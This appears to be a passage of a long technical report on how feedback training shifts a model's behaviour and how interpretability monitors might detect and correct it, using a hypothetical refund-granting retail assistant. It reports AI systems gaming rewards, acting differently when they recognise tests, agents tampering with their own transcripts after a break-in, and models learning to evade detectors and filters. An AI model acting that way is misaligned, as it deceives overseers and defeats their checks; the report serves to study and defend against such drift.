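Goodfire is building the method into Silico, its platform for designing models, and its article invites readers to sign up. Because Goodfire has a commercial interest in the method, outside replication would be useful, but it is limited so far. Ai2 (2026) published an account of the work in September and accepts the findings about its own dataset. It explains that open data made Goodfire's experiments possible, but doesn't report rerunning them.

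A separate group of researchers also found a loss of safety when they scored a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 265 values after each stage of training. Its scores on safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell back during DPO.

The same researchers tried to predict such changes from the training data for several models by measuring how far the activations the data produced pointed towards each value. They usually predicted the order better than chance, but considered the results inconclusive. Much of the success came from a general tendency to refuse or comply, which moved many values together. Their method differs from Goodfire's, so the results neither confirm nor refute the 0.9.

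Any comparison of chosen and rejected responses can wrongly predict the effect of training, as one of their failures shows. In a dataset of harmful requests, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, which suggested that training would make the model safer. But the chosen responses were less safe than those the model would have written itself, and training made the model less safe. If the retailer's pairs include replies from human agents or another model, the retailer should also compare the chosen replies with the assistant's own.

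### Which features do people choose?

Goodfire's method requires access to the model's activations, but the method in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text of the responses. A separate model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair of responses, the researchers subtract one embedding from the other, and they train a small SAE on the differences. The SAE has 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A language model describes each feature from five examples, and another checks the description on 300 more pairs.

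They then fit a regression for each feature:

probability that response A wins = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)

The feature's value is positive when A shows it more than B and negative when B shows it more. So b measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning, after allowing for people's preference about length. Movva and colleagues convert b into a change in win rate, in percentage points. The table gives results from five of the seven datasets they analysed.

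| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

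Users of LMArena, a site where the public votes on pairs of anonymous answers, voted against refusals more than anything else. Many of those refusals were correct, and the winning response was often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, people preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests. Companies often mix such datasets, which makes it hard to predict what a model will learn from them. A retailer that pooled customers' ratings with its staff's judgements could have the same problem.

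The penalty for sustainability probably arose because the subject wasn't relevant to most of the prompts, not because the annotators were hostile to the environment. Three-quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But just as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye, a model that trains on these choices could learn to avoid sustainability even where it matters.

Two checks suggest that the features capture something real about annotators' preferences. On average across the datasets, predicting annotators' choices from the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. When annotators had explained their choices, one of the active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

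Movva and colleagues also tested the refusal feature by swapping the winner and loser in the 1,000 LMArena pairs that expressed it most strongly, then training a reward model on the changed data. The swap raised accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and barely changed the other scores. This suggests that much of the unsafe preference came from a small set of pairs.

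The method has a serious limitation for refund disputes. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. Whether a refund is correct depends on the policy and the order date, which may not appear in the reply. A feature for granting refunds would cover both proper and improper refunds, so the retailer would have to separate the two before running the regression.

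Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. If both replies in a pair refuse the refund, the retailer learns nothing about refunds from the customer's choice between them. If the assistant concedes in 2% of disputes and the retailer samples two replies to each, only about 39 pairs in 1,000 contain one concession and one refusal. The retailer can count these pairs before asking anyone to judge them.

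### Flagging examples with a trait direction

A company that is worried about a particular trait can score training examples for it directly. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared each response in a dataset with the model's own response to the same prompt. They projected both onto a trait direction, as described in the previous section, and took the difference. If a training response scores 1.4 for sycophancy and the model's own response scores 0.9, the difference is 0.5, and training on that example pushes the model towards sycophancy.

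The retailer would have to adapt this method, because its logged replies come from last week's checkpoint and on average won't differ from what that checkpoint would naturally write. It would need to compare the replies that earned a thumbs-up with all the replies the assistant gave. The result also means little by itself, because a direction may have a general component that most datasets share, so it is safer to compare one week's feedback with another's.

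To check such scores, *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks the examples by their influence on a trait, removes some, and retrains the model. If the ranking is right, removing the most influential examples should reduce the trait the most. In experiments on data such as bad medical advice and insecure code, some harmful examples were also more harmful than others, a difference that a filter would miss if it treated every flagged example alike.

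Scores for a whole dataset can be hard to interpret even when the directions are good. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight trait directions to two kinds of training text that teach a model false facts. Each direction identified its own trait perfectly on held-out examples, but only the sycophancy direction separated the two kinds of text for every fact. The directions for evil and callousness often pointed the opposite way from sycophancy. *Knowingly Wrong* also warns that this screening can't flag a problem nobody has anticipated.

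### Having a language model read the data

A company could ask a language model what its feedback data will teach, without examining a model's internals. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a sensible procedure for comparing two sets of responses, in which a language model lists the differences between the responses in each pair and then summarises the lists in batches.

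Goodfire's method measures features of the data, but what training will do with them is still a prediction. Goodfire therefore goes too far when it objects that a language model has to guess what training will do, whereas its own method can measure it. The two approaches should be compared by how well they predict the effect of training.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well readers can predict what a dataset will teach a model. Machine-learning researchers and a version of GPT-5.6 were shown 64 small datasets with unexpected effects and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. Most datasets caused several, so a random guess was right half the time. The machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time.

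The model predicted better than the researchers, but the 86% overstates how well it could predict. In 57% of trials it named the behaviour that the dataset was designed to cause, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guessing. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Always giving that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. The retailer also wouldn't have a list of eight behaviours to choose from.

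Training data may teach a model something that no reader can see in it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used datasets that gave models a preference, such as for pandas, even though people and language models had removed every visible reference to the preferred thing. Keyword searches and GPT-4o predicted no effect. To predict the effect without training the model, the researchers averaged its activations over the training examples, added a multiple of that average to its activations while it answered questions, and counted how often it named the preferred thing. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

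| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction was close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Training on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so that fall may have had little to do with the hidden bias. Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but a company can't tell which multiple is best before it knows the outcome. They also had to know which questions to ask, because they wouldn't have found the preference for pandas without asking about animals.

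For ordinary feedback, as for comparing two checkpoints, it is still cheaper to start with a language model, but it can miss small imbalances. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one concession and one refusal, and the concession wins 550 times. That is 3.2 standard errors from an even split, and enough to move the assistant a little every week. But a language model that summarises the pairs will find many concessions among both the preferred and the rejected responses, and may not mention them. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as an earlier method based on prompting. The earlier method also missed the unsafe votes on LMArena. The retailer could have a language model suggest features and then count them.

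### Charting each week's feedback

The natural next step is to repeat the analysis every week, but this is an extrapolation because the studies above all analysed fixed datasets. Goodfire's future plans include online training with live views of the concepts that the training strengthens. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also leaves to future work how different training data shift a model's persona.

The retailer would keep the SAE and its clusters fixed so that it could compare week 20 with week 1. For each feature and each type of conversation, it would calculate the reward advantage, which is the average reward of replies with the feature minus the average for replies without it. The calculation has to use the full reward and the data left after filtering. A chart of thumbs-up ratings alone would have missed Composer's broken tool calls, because their advantage came from a rule for discarding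 examples.

If conceding earns 0.1β more reward than refusing every week, the chart of that advantage is flat, and an engineer who looks only for changes will miss the problem. When each update is anchored to the previous checkpoint, the retailer should also divide each week's advantage by β and add up the results. After ten weeks the total is 1, so the odds of conceding have grown by a factor of e, which gives the 5.3% concession rate calculated earlier.

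The advantage and the frequency of a feature can also change independently. If the advantage of conceding jumps while the assistant concedes as often as before, the customers or the mix of people who leave ratings has probably changed. If the assistant concedes more often while the advantage stays steady, the model is learning from a preference that was already in the feedback.

Rare behaviour still takes time to measure. Suppose customers rate 500 disputes a week, of which 10 ended in a wrongful concession. With the satisfaction rates used earlier, nine or ten of those 10 would typically get a thumbs-up. That would happen about 5% of the time even if concessions were no more popular than refusals. After four weeks, there would be 40 concessions and about 38 thumbs-up, a result that chance would produce less than once in a million times. So about 2,000 rated disputes can show that the feedback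 favours concessions, while detecting one update's effect on behaviour took 76,000 responses per version. The difference arises because the gap in approval is 35 percentage points, while the change in behaviour is only 0.2 points.

The retailer needs evidence that strong because it would be watching 814 clusters. Testing each one weekly at the 5% level would produce about 2,100 false alarms a year, so a CUSUM with a high limit would again be the better choice.

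Before relying on the chart, the retailer could test it on past updates. It has the feedback for each update and the checkpoints from before and after, so it can use the feedback to predict how features would change and compare those predictions with the actual changes. It should also compare the method with a much simpler forecast, that each feature will change this week by as much as it did last week. When drift is steady, the simple forecast will also do well, so a high R² for the method would not justify a purchase.

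## Do internal features reveal a shift before behaviour does?

The retailer can chart the feedback to see what an update is likely to teach the model, but still has to find out what the model learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that its proposed check of refusal features after every batch of updates could work better than behavioural tests. Those tests cover only a tiny part of all possible prompts, whereas an engineer who has identified the 50 features that implement refusal only has to check those 50. A safety mechanism might also decay while the model still passes most of its tests, and checking the features would reveal this before the behaviour changed.

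The Initiative calls this a research gap, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of the argument. The experiments give much stronger support to the claim that internal checks can take little compute than to the claim that these checks reveal a shift before behaviour does.

### Why a feature might move first

Suppose the assistant refuses improper refunds whenever a refusal feature's strength is above 1. The strength starts at 3, and each weekly update lowers it by 0.2. The assistant refuses these refunds for nine weeks and starts granting them in the tenth. Replaying disputes would not reveal the shift until then, but a chart of the feature's strength would show the decline within a few weeks.

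The drift in the retailer's case has no hidden phase like this, because the concession rate starts to rise in the first week. The rise is just hard to measure. A feature could still help because it gives a number for every dispute, while a reply shows only whether the model conceded. If the placating feature rises by 0.06 with each update and varies between disputes as much as before, about 540 disputes are enough to detect the rise 80% of the time. Detecting the same update from the concession rate took 76,000 replies per version. The estimate of 540 assumes that the engineers chose the feature in advance and that it tracks concessions.

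However, the retailer can get a similar advantage without any features. For each archived dispute, it could keep one reply that concedes and one that refuses, and calculate the probability of each reply under each checkpoint. Under the ideal update described earlier, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities rises by 0.1 a week. If that rise varies between disputes with a standard deviation of 1, about 780 disputes are enough to detect it. So a feature that outperforms a simple count of concessions may not outperform the best output test.

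### Does the alarm come early?

The most direct evidence on timing concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tracked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters during such training. The researchers used seven trait directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

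Every ten training steps, the researchers measured how far the model's average activation on neutral prompts had moved along each of the seven directions since the start of training. A statistical model used these measurements to estimate how often that checkpoint would give misaligned answers. For each language model, the researchers fitted this monitor on 12 training runs and tested it on nine more, which used three new datasets. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers misaligned.

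| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The single "evil" direction is a persona vector like those of Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, who proposed them partly for monitoring shifts during training. It missed few dangerous checkpoints, but at its false-alarm rate, a company that updates its model weekly would investigate about 13 harmless checkpoints a year, compared with about one using the seven directions. The SAE monitor may have done poorly partly because it had only 12 runs from which to learn which of many features mattered.

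The seven-direction monitor was accurate but rarely early. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the measured rate crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterwards. Its average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. All five of its false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as short warnings.

This is weaker evidence against early warning than it seems. The researchers trained the monitor to estimate the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so a perfect monitor would raise the alarm exactly when the rate crossed 6%. To test for early warning, they would have to train it to predict the rate several checkpoints later. The runs were also short, with 13 checkpoints each, and a monitor might give more notice of a change that takes months.

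OpenAI has reported an internal signal that sometimes appeared before the change in behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o to give incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a version trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. One SAE feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

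According to Wang and colleagues, this feature sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before their tests of sampled answers showed any. This is the kind of warning the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes for, but a company can't tell from "sometimes" how often to expect it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the methods preliminary and says they could become an early-warning system.

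In another experiment, the signal came before performance fell but not before the behaviour that caused the fall. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two training runs in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory by negotiating, forming alliances and sometimes betraying one another. One run succeeded and the other stalled. Their rewards looked alike until the ninth of 25 batches, but SAE features could distinguish the two runs' games from the sixth batch onward.

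Most of this signal came from one feature, which was active when the model used the tool that ends a phase of the game. The model in the successful run was learning to use the tool correctly, and the model in the failed run wasn't. A count of tool calls should have shown the difference just as early. The SAE couldn't have revealed anything that wasn't in the transcripts, because it belonged to a separate model, Gemma 3, which only read them. The researchers had also labelled the games by run, so their classifier could show that the runs differed at batch six but not which one would fail.

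### How much must engineers know beforehand?

The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* had to be calibrated on examples of the danger it was meant to detect. When the researchers removed all three harmful-advice datasets from an enlarged set of calibration data, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. It missed 68% when they also removed a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports, the only remaining dataset that had made all four models misaligned.

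The monitor's miss rate also depended on the model and the training method. A version fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, but only 16.4% after recalibration. The original runs had used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights. When the researchers instead trained all the weights of the same models, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.

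The monitor's most serious failure was that, even after recalibration, it didn't reliably detect models that were already misaligned when monitoring began. This may be because it measures movement from the starting model, and a model that has already gone wrong may not move much further. The retailer should therefore measure changes in features relative to its original checkpoint, for the same reason that it keeps a fixed baseline when it replays disputes.

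Harmless updates also shift a model's activations. The researchers trained pairs of models on the same questions about extreme sports, one with dangerous answers and the other with safe ones. In the Llama model, the safe answers caused 72% as much movement along the trait directions as the dangerous ones, but almost no misalignment. The monitor used the pattern across all seven directions as well as the amount of movement. Across the four models, it missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. An alarm based only on the amount of movement would have done worse.

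OpenAI's researchers found the relevant features without naming a trait first. They ranked 2.1 million SAE features by how much each one's activation rose after the bad training, steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. But they already had misaligned models to compare and 44 prompts that exposed the problem. Once they found the toxic persona feature, checking a new model for it was easy. In their study, the rise in the best features on a single prompt was enough to separate the aligned models from the misaligned ones.

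The finding doesn't seem to be limited to GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after misaligned training. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation grew stronger, while features related to safety and to being an assistant grew weaker. Steering an aligned model with a single feature could make as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

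Customer feedback may not produce this pattern, though. Wang and colleagues found that training a model to hack rewards on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment. Ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The retailer's assistant could give away a lot of money without becoming broadly misaligned, and an alarm based on the toxic persona might not go off.

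In the Diplomacy study, Yan and colleagues searched more broadly, looking for any feature that grew stronger or weaker over the successful run. They then had a language model group the features that seemed to describe similar behaviour. For comparison, they had one language model summarise every game and then every batch of games. A second model used these summaries to propose ways in which play had changed.

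The SAE features picked up details of wording, such as role-play as Napoleon with royal titles, ultimatums, and reasoning interrupted by "Wait". The summaries described strategy over whole games, including alliances against Germany and fewer mistakes with tools. A company using only one method would have missed most of what the other found.

To test whether the findings were useful, the researchers asked a language model which of two excerpts came from early in training and which from late, with and without a finding as a hint. By their count, 26 of 29 grouped SAE features significantly improved its accuracy, compared with 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 findings from the summaries. The last two figures are puzzling, because none of the examples the paper lists for those groups is statistically significant. The test favoured the SAE, because each excerpt was only 250 tokens long and the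 summaries described patterns that take a whole game to develop.

People found the hints harder to use. Hints based on 7 of 12 grouped SAE features raised their accuracy, as did a hint based on 1 of 6 findings from the summaries. A hint about diplomacy in foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, probably in part because several excerpts contained no foreign language. Yet three developers of the game environment had rated the summaries slightly more helpful than the grouped features. If the retailer's engineers like a monitor's explanations, that is only weak evidence that the explanations help.

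The researchers also added ten of the SAE-derived behaviours to the instructions of an untrained model. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, which suggests some of the behaviours help win games. The researchers report a p-value of 0.006. However, given the reported spread and only ten games in each condition, the difference is about 2.1 standard errors, so the result is borderline.

For a company, their most useful discovery was that the model developed a habit nobody had rewarded. The model earned a small reward for each message it sent during certain phases, and late in training it began to send duplicates. While looking into this, the researchers noticed that it was also writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both trends, but it could have found the diary duplicates by itself only if somebody had thought to search the diary.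 The same could happen to the retailer if customers rewarded repeated reassurance and the assistant started repeating itself in its notes for the warehouse.

### Would an output test have done as well?

In some of OpenAI's experiments, reading the model's written reasoning was enough to reveal a problem. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad advice or insecure code. Its reasoning then sometimes referred to another persona, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". But models don't always write down such signs, which is one reason to look for reward hacking in their activations.

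Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three open models on either ordinary instructions or examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier on SAE features to tell the two versions apart as the models generated text. They then applied it to new versions whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were hacks and treated its labels as correct.

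On the mixed versions, the classifier's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of hacks caught, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. But these scores can't show that activations reveal more than outputs do, because a hack that the classifier caught and GPT-4o missed would count as an error. The classifier may also have learned to recognise differences in style between the two training sets, since it never saw individual answers labelled as hacks or honest attempts.

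"Early" here means early in a response, not early in a series of updates. The signal was strongest near the beginning of the written reasoning in Llama, but near the end in Qwen. The average signal generally rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data, which is more encouraging for tracking drift. But Wilhelm and colleagues trained on each mixture separately, so the study doesn't show how the signal would change as one model went through repeated updates.

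Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) makes a stronger claim for looking inside models. It reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. This count seems broad, since its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and recognising an evaluation, as well as copying memorised solutions. Goodfire used simple, artificial code examples to find an internal direction that accompanies this behaviour. One of the internet passages that most activated the direction was about manufacturers who design computers to do well in speed tests rather than in ordinary use.

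According to Goodfire, its probes caught hacks that language models missed when monitoring the written reasoning, and the probes worked well outside their training data. They also cost far less to run than having a language model read everything an agent writes. Written records can also be unreliable. Goodfire points out that when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, some tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

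This result comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and is evidence that a model's internals can reveal something a plain reading misses. The probes detect hacks in progress, so the result doesn't show that the signal comes before the behaviour. They could still give a useful warning about the next checkpoint. If a probe flags a hack during training, engineers can pause the run and fix the faulty task before further updates reward the same hack. Goodfire is still studying how much such interventions would help.

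Examining a model's internals has the clearest advantage over testing its behaviour when the model behaves differently under test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a model that keeps learning could learn to recognise formal or systematic questions as tests and answer them more cautiously. More tests of the same kind would then add to the false reassurance.

Anthropic looked for this when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The pair earned more reward for closer reconstructions, so a description had to preserve information from the activation. In the audit, these descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes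 took a situation to be an evaluation without saying so. The researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods.

The retailer releases only the checkpoints that pass its tests. Over many updates, this could favour a checkpoint that is strict in archived disputes and lenient with live customers, even though customers' ratings don't reward the assistant for recognising tests. Comparing the refusal features in archived disputes with those in similar live ones would help to check for this, as would comparing the concession rates, which is simpler.

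### What has been tested on real products?

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* suggests that, before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, good debugging tools might have helped it trace its testers' feeling that the model was off to particular changes in behaviour and their causes. This is plausible but untested. OpenAI could test this by giving the old and new versions to engineers who don't know what went wrong. Some would compare the models' features, and others would have a language model compare the models' answers. The second group might well finish first, because flattery is easy to see in text once somebody looks for it.

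Companies have already used internal monitors in live products, but for narrower jobs. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) describes earlier work at Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, where probes on SAE features detected personal data in production. Researchers had trained these probes on artificial examples, and the probes worked better on real traffic than other kinds of probe did. However, the engineers knew exactly what they were looking for, and they checked individual texts, not changes between checkpoints.

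Mallagundla and Patel built a monitor for single-purpose assistants like the retailer's. It labels the topic of each token as the assistant writes, so a company could stop a billing assistant that had begun to give legal advice. They trained it on artificial conversations covering seven topics, including customer service. Detectors that read raw activations instead of SAE features had to be several times larger to match it, so the SAE made a smaller monitor possible. The monitor could catch an assistant that goes off topic within a reply, but not one that grants a wrongful refund, because refunds are on topic.

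None of these studies tests whether internal features give early warning in a product that a company trains on live customer interactions. The fine-tuning experiments used fixed datasets, the reinforcement-learning runs used a game or an automated grader, and Anthropic's audit examined a model before release.

A company that keeps its old checkpoints could run the missing test on them. The retailer could go back over a year of updates and find the week when the feature chart, the probabilities of fixed replies, and the count of concessions would each first have raised an alarm. All three methods should use the same number of disputes and have the same false alarm rate.

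The engineers would also have to choose the features using only what they could have known at the time, because with hindsight it is easy to find a feature that seems predictive. Even if all 65,536 features moved up or down at random each week, about 4,096 would rise in all four weeks before the concessions became noticeable.

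## How can drift be corrected once its source is found?

Suppose the retailer has traced its wrongful refunds to the ratings that customers give in disputes. It has released 20 weekly updates, each anchored to the previous checkpoint, and the assistant now concedes in 13% of disputes instead of 2%. The retailer has to keep the next update from making this worse and undo what the last 20 did, but some remedies do only one of these.

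### Remedies that need no interpretability

The quickest remedy is to restore the original checkpoint, but this loses five months of improvements, and the drift will start again unless the retailer also changes the feedback. The retailer could recover some of the improvements by retraining the old checkpoint on the stored conversations without the ratings from disputes. That would take up to 20 training runs and a new round of tests.

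Repairing the reward takes less computing time. Cursor did this when it started counting broken tool calls as failures, and the retailer could do it by no longer using ratings from disputes. If the reference moves, though, this only stops the rise. Once conceding earns the same as refusing, the assistant has no incentive to concede less, so the rate stays at 13%. To return to 2%, the retailer has to make conceding earn less than refusing, by 0.1β for 20 updates or by 2β for one. Staff would have to check refunds against the policy, because ratings don't show which refunds were wrong, and their time is the main cost. Repairing the reward also leaves old training data in place, which is why goblins still appeared in GPT-5.5's output.

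Anchoring every update to the original model would keep the rate of conceding near 2.2%, as calculated earlier, but it would limit improvements just as much. A compromise is to change the reference model once a quarter. In the ideal case, the odds of conceding then grow by a factor of 1.105 four times a year instead of 52 times, and the rate after a year is about 3% instead of 79%. A good habit with the same small advantage would also grow from 2% to only 3%, so the retailer would have to give stronger rewards to the habits it wants.

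The retailer can also mix older data into each update. Suppose it trains the assistant to imitate replies that earned a thumbs-up, which multiplies the odds of conceding by 1.58 a week. If a fifth of the examples come from the original checkpoint, the concession rate still climbs to about 48% before leveling off. If half do, it levels off at 4.4%. But using enough old data to keep the rate low also slows down everything else the assistant should be learning. Staff also have to check the old replies, which go out of date when the policy changes.

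For refunds, the best remedy may be outside the model. The retailer's payment software could check the order date and block any refund that the policy doesn't allow. This works only for rules that software can check, which excludes most disputes about damaged goods. The assistant might also keep promising refunds that the software blocks, so the retailer would still have to correct the model.

### Four ways to change what an update teaches

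These remedies remove useful lessons along with unwanted ones. If the retailer drops all ratings from disputes, for example, it also loses customers' opinions of the explanations. Bhalla and colleagues compared four methods that try to remove one lesson from an update and keep the rest. Each adds another way to account for people's preferences during training, so that there is less pressure on the model to learn the unwanted trait.

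Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual tokens, in which the trait explains why one response was preferred over another. For example, the retailer might drop every pair in which a wrongful concession was preferred over a refusal.

Inoculation prompting means instructing the model to show the unwanted trait during training. The retailer would add an instruction such as "Give the customer any refund they ask for", train on the same replies, and remove the instruction before release. Because the instruction already makes concessions likely, producing them requires less change to the weights. Researchers used this method to try to keep a model from learning to talk about goblins, instructing it during training to mention them three to six times per answer.

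Activation steering does something similar inside the model. During training, engineers add the trait direction to the activations, which makes the trait more likely without changing the weights, and they stop adding it before release. People normally use steering for the opposite purpose, to bring out a trait in a finished model.

Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait, which can come from an SAE feature, a probe or a trait direction:

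new reward = old reward − λ × trait score

Suppose conceding earns 0.1β more than refusing, and concessions score 0.5 higher on the trait. Setting λ to 0.2β cancels the advantage, and a larger λ makes conceding earn less than refusing. In DPO, the correction goes inside the earlier formula:

−log σ(β × [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected] + λ × [trait score of chosen − trait score of rejected])

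At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero. If the customer chose a concession and the λ term is 2, the pair's gradient is about a quarter as large as it would be without the term. If the customer chose a refusal and the λ term is −2, the gradient is about 1.8 times as large. The correction changes the weight of the whole pair, so the model also learns less from a clear explanation that happened to accompany a concession.

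### What the interventions fixed

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the methods on traits they had planted themselves: mentions of goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoidance of conflict. All four methods generally reduced these traits. For filtering, the researchers removed single words, because removing all the planted examples would have recreated the normal training run. This made mentions of goblins easy to remove, but it worked less well on traits that spread through a whole reply, such as cheerfulness.

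The sample answers show the effect. When a user asked for a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, a joke language, the model with planted formality began with "Indubitably", while the version trained with reward shaping began with "Certainly!"

A direction that detects a trait well may still be poor at producing it. The direction for conflict avoidance identified the trait in new replies with an F1 of 0.97. But when the researchers used it to steer the model, the answers scored 0.2 out of 2 on a combined rating of the trait, fluency and following the request. Engineers should therefore test a direction on the task they plan to use it for.

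Behaviour that models learned from the ordinary Dolci preference data was harder to correct.

| Behaviour after DPO | Result of the best intervention |
|---|---|
| Heavy formatting | Close to the level before DPO, but other kinds of formatting changed too |
| Complying with harmful requests | More refusals, without a matching rise in refusals of harmless requests |
| Inventing links on sensitive topics | Partly reduced |
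| Praising nonsense about physics | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Writing the questionable fan fiction | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Recognising which benchmark a question came from | No statistically reliable reduction |

When the researchers in the formatting experiments targeted one habit, such as bold text, others, such as tables and emoji, often became rarer too. Some probes seemed to respond to formatting in general. SAE features were more specific but removed less of the formatting, perhaps because separate features cover bold text in different contexts. Similarly, the retailer's probe for concessions might respond to generosity in general, and penalising it could make the assistant refuse refunds that customers are owed. After any correction, the retailer should count refunds that were wrongly refused as well as those wrongly granted.

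Reward shaping worked best for restoring refusals of harmful requests across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Filtering can only keep a model from learning something in the data, whereas reward shaping with a larger λ can teach it more caution than the data contain. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit here, and the researchers dropped it.

However, using reward shaping to make a model more playful lowered its score on general tests roughly in proportion to λ. Using it against general sycophancy only brought sycophancy back to about its level before DPO. An even larger λ reduced accuracy without making the model any less sycophantic.

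The worst failures involved combinations of concepts, such as praise and physics, which are each usually harmless alone. The fan fiction persisted after the researchers filtered out matching examples. They found many more such stories in the earlier fine-tuning data, and suspect that rewards for other fan fiction strengthened what the model had already learned. Goodfire expects that fully removing the invented links will require other methods, such as rewriting some of the data.

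A wrongful refund is also a combination of two things, a refund and a policy that doesn't allow it, so the retailer should expect its problem to be one of the harder ones. A penalty based on staff audits seems likely to work better than one on a concession feature, because the auditors can see the policy and the order. The feature could help the auditors choose which conversations to read.

### Can training teach a model to evade the detector?

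Training can lower a trait score by removing the behaviour, or by changing the model so that the detector no longer recognises the behaviour. If the retailer penalises its concession feature, the assistant might keep conceding but represent concessions differently in its activations. The feature chart would then show an improvement, but the retailer could no longer use the feature to detect or correct the concessions.

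Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that simple versions of this training fail in this way. Deleting a concept's direction from each weight update eventually fails too, it says, because the model learns another way to express the concept. Goodfire argues that better methods avoid working against what the model learns from the data.

Its main example is an experiment on reducing hallucinations, or invented facts, that used a probe's score as the reward. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training couldn't improve its score just by rearranging its own activations and had to write different text. According to Goodfire, this kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

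A frozen copy prevents one kind of evasion, but the model could still learn wording that the copy misreads. Text-only detectors have this problem too. When Williams and colleagues used a language model to filter out deceptive booking chats, the trained model learned subtler tricks that the filter missed.

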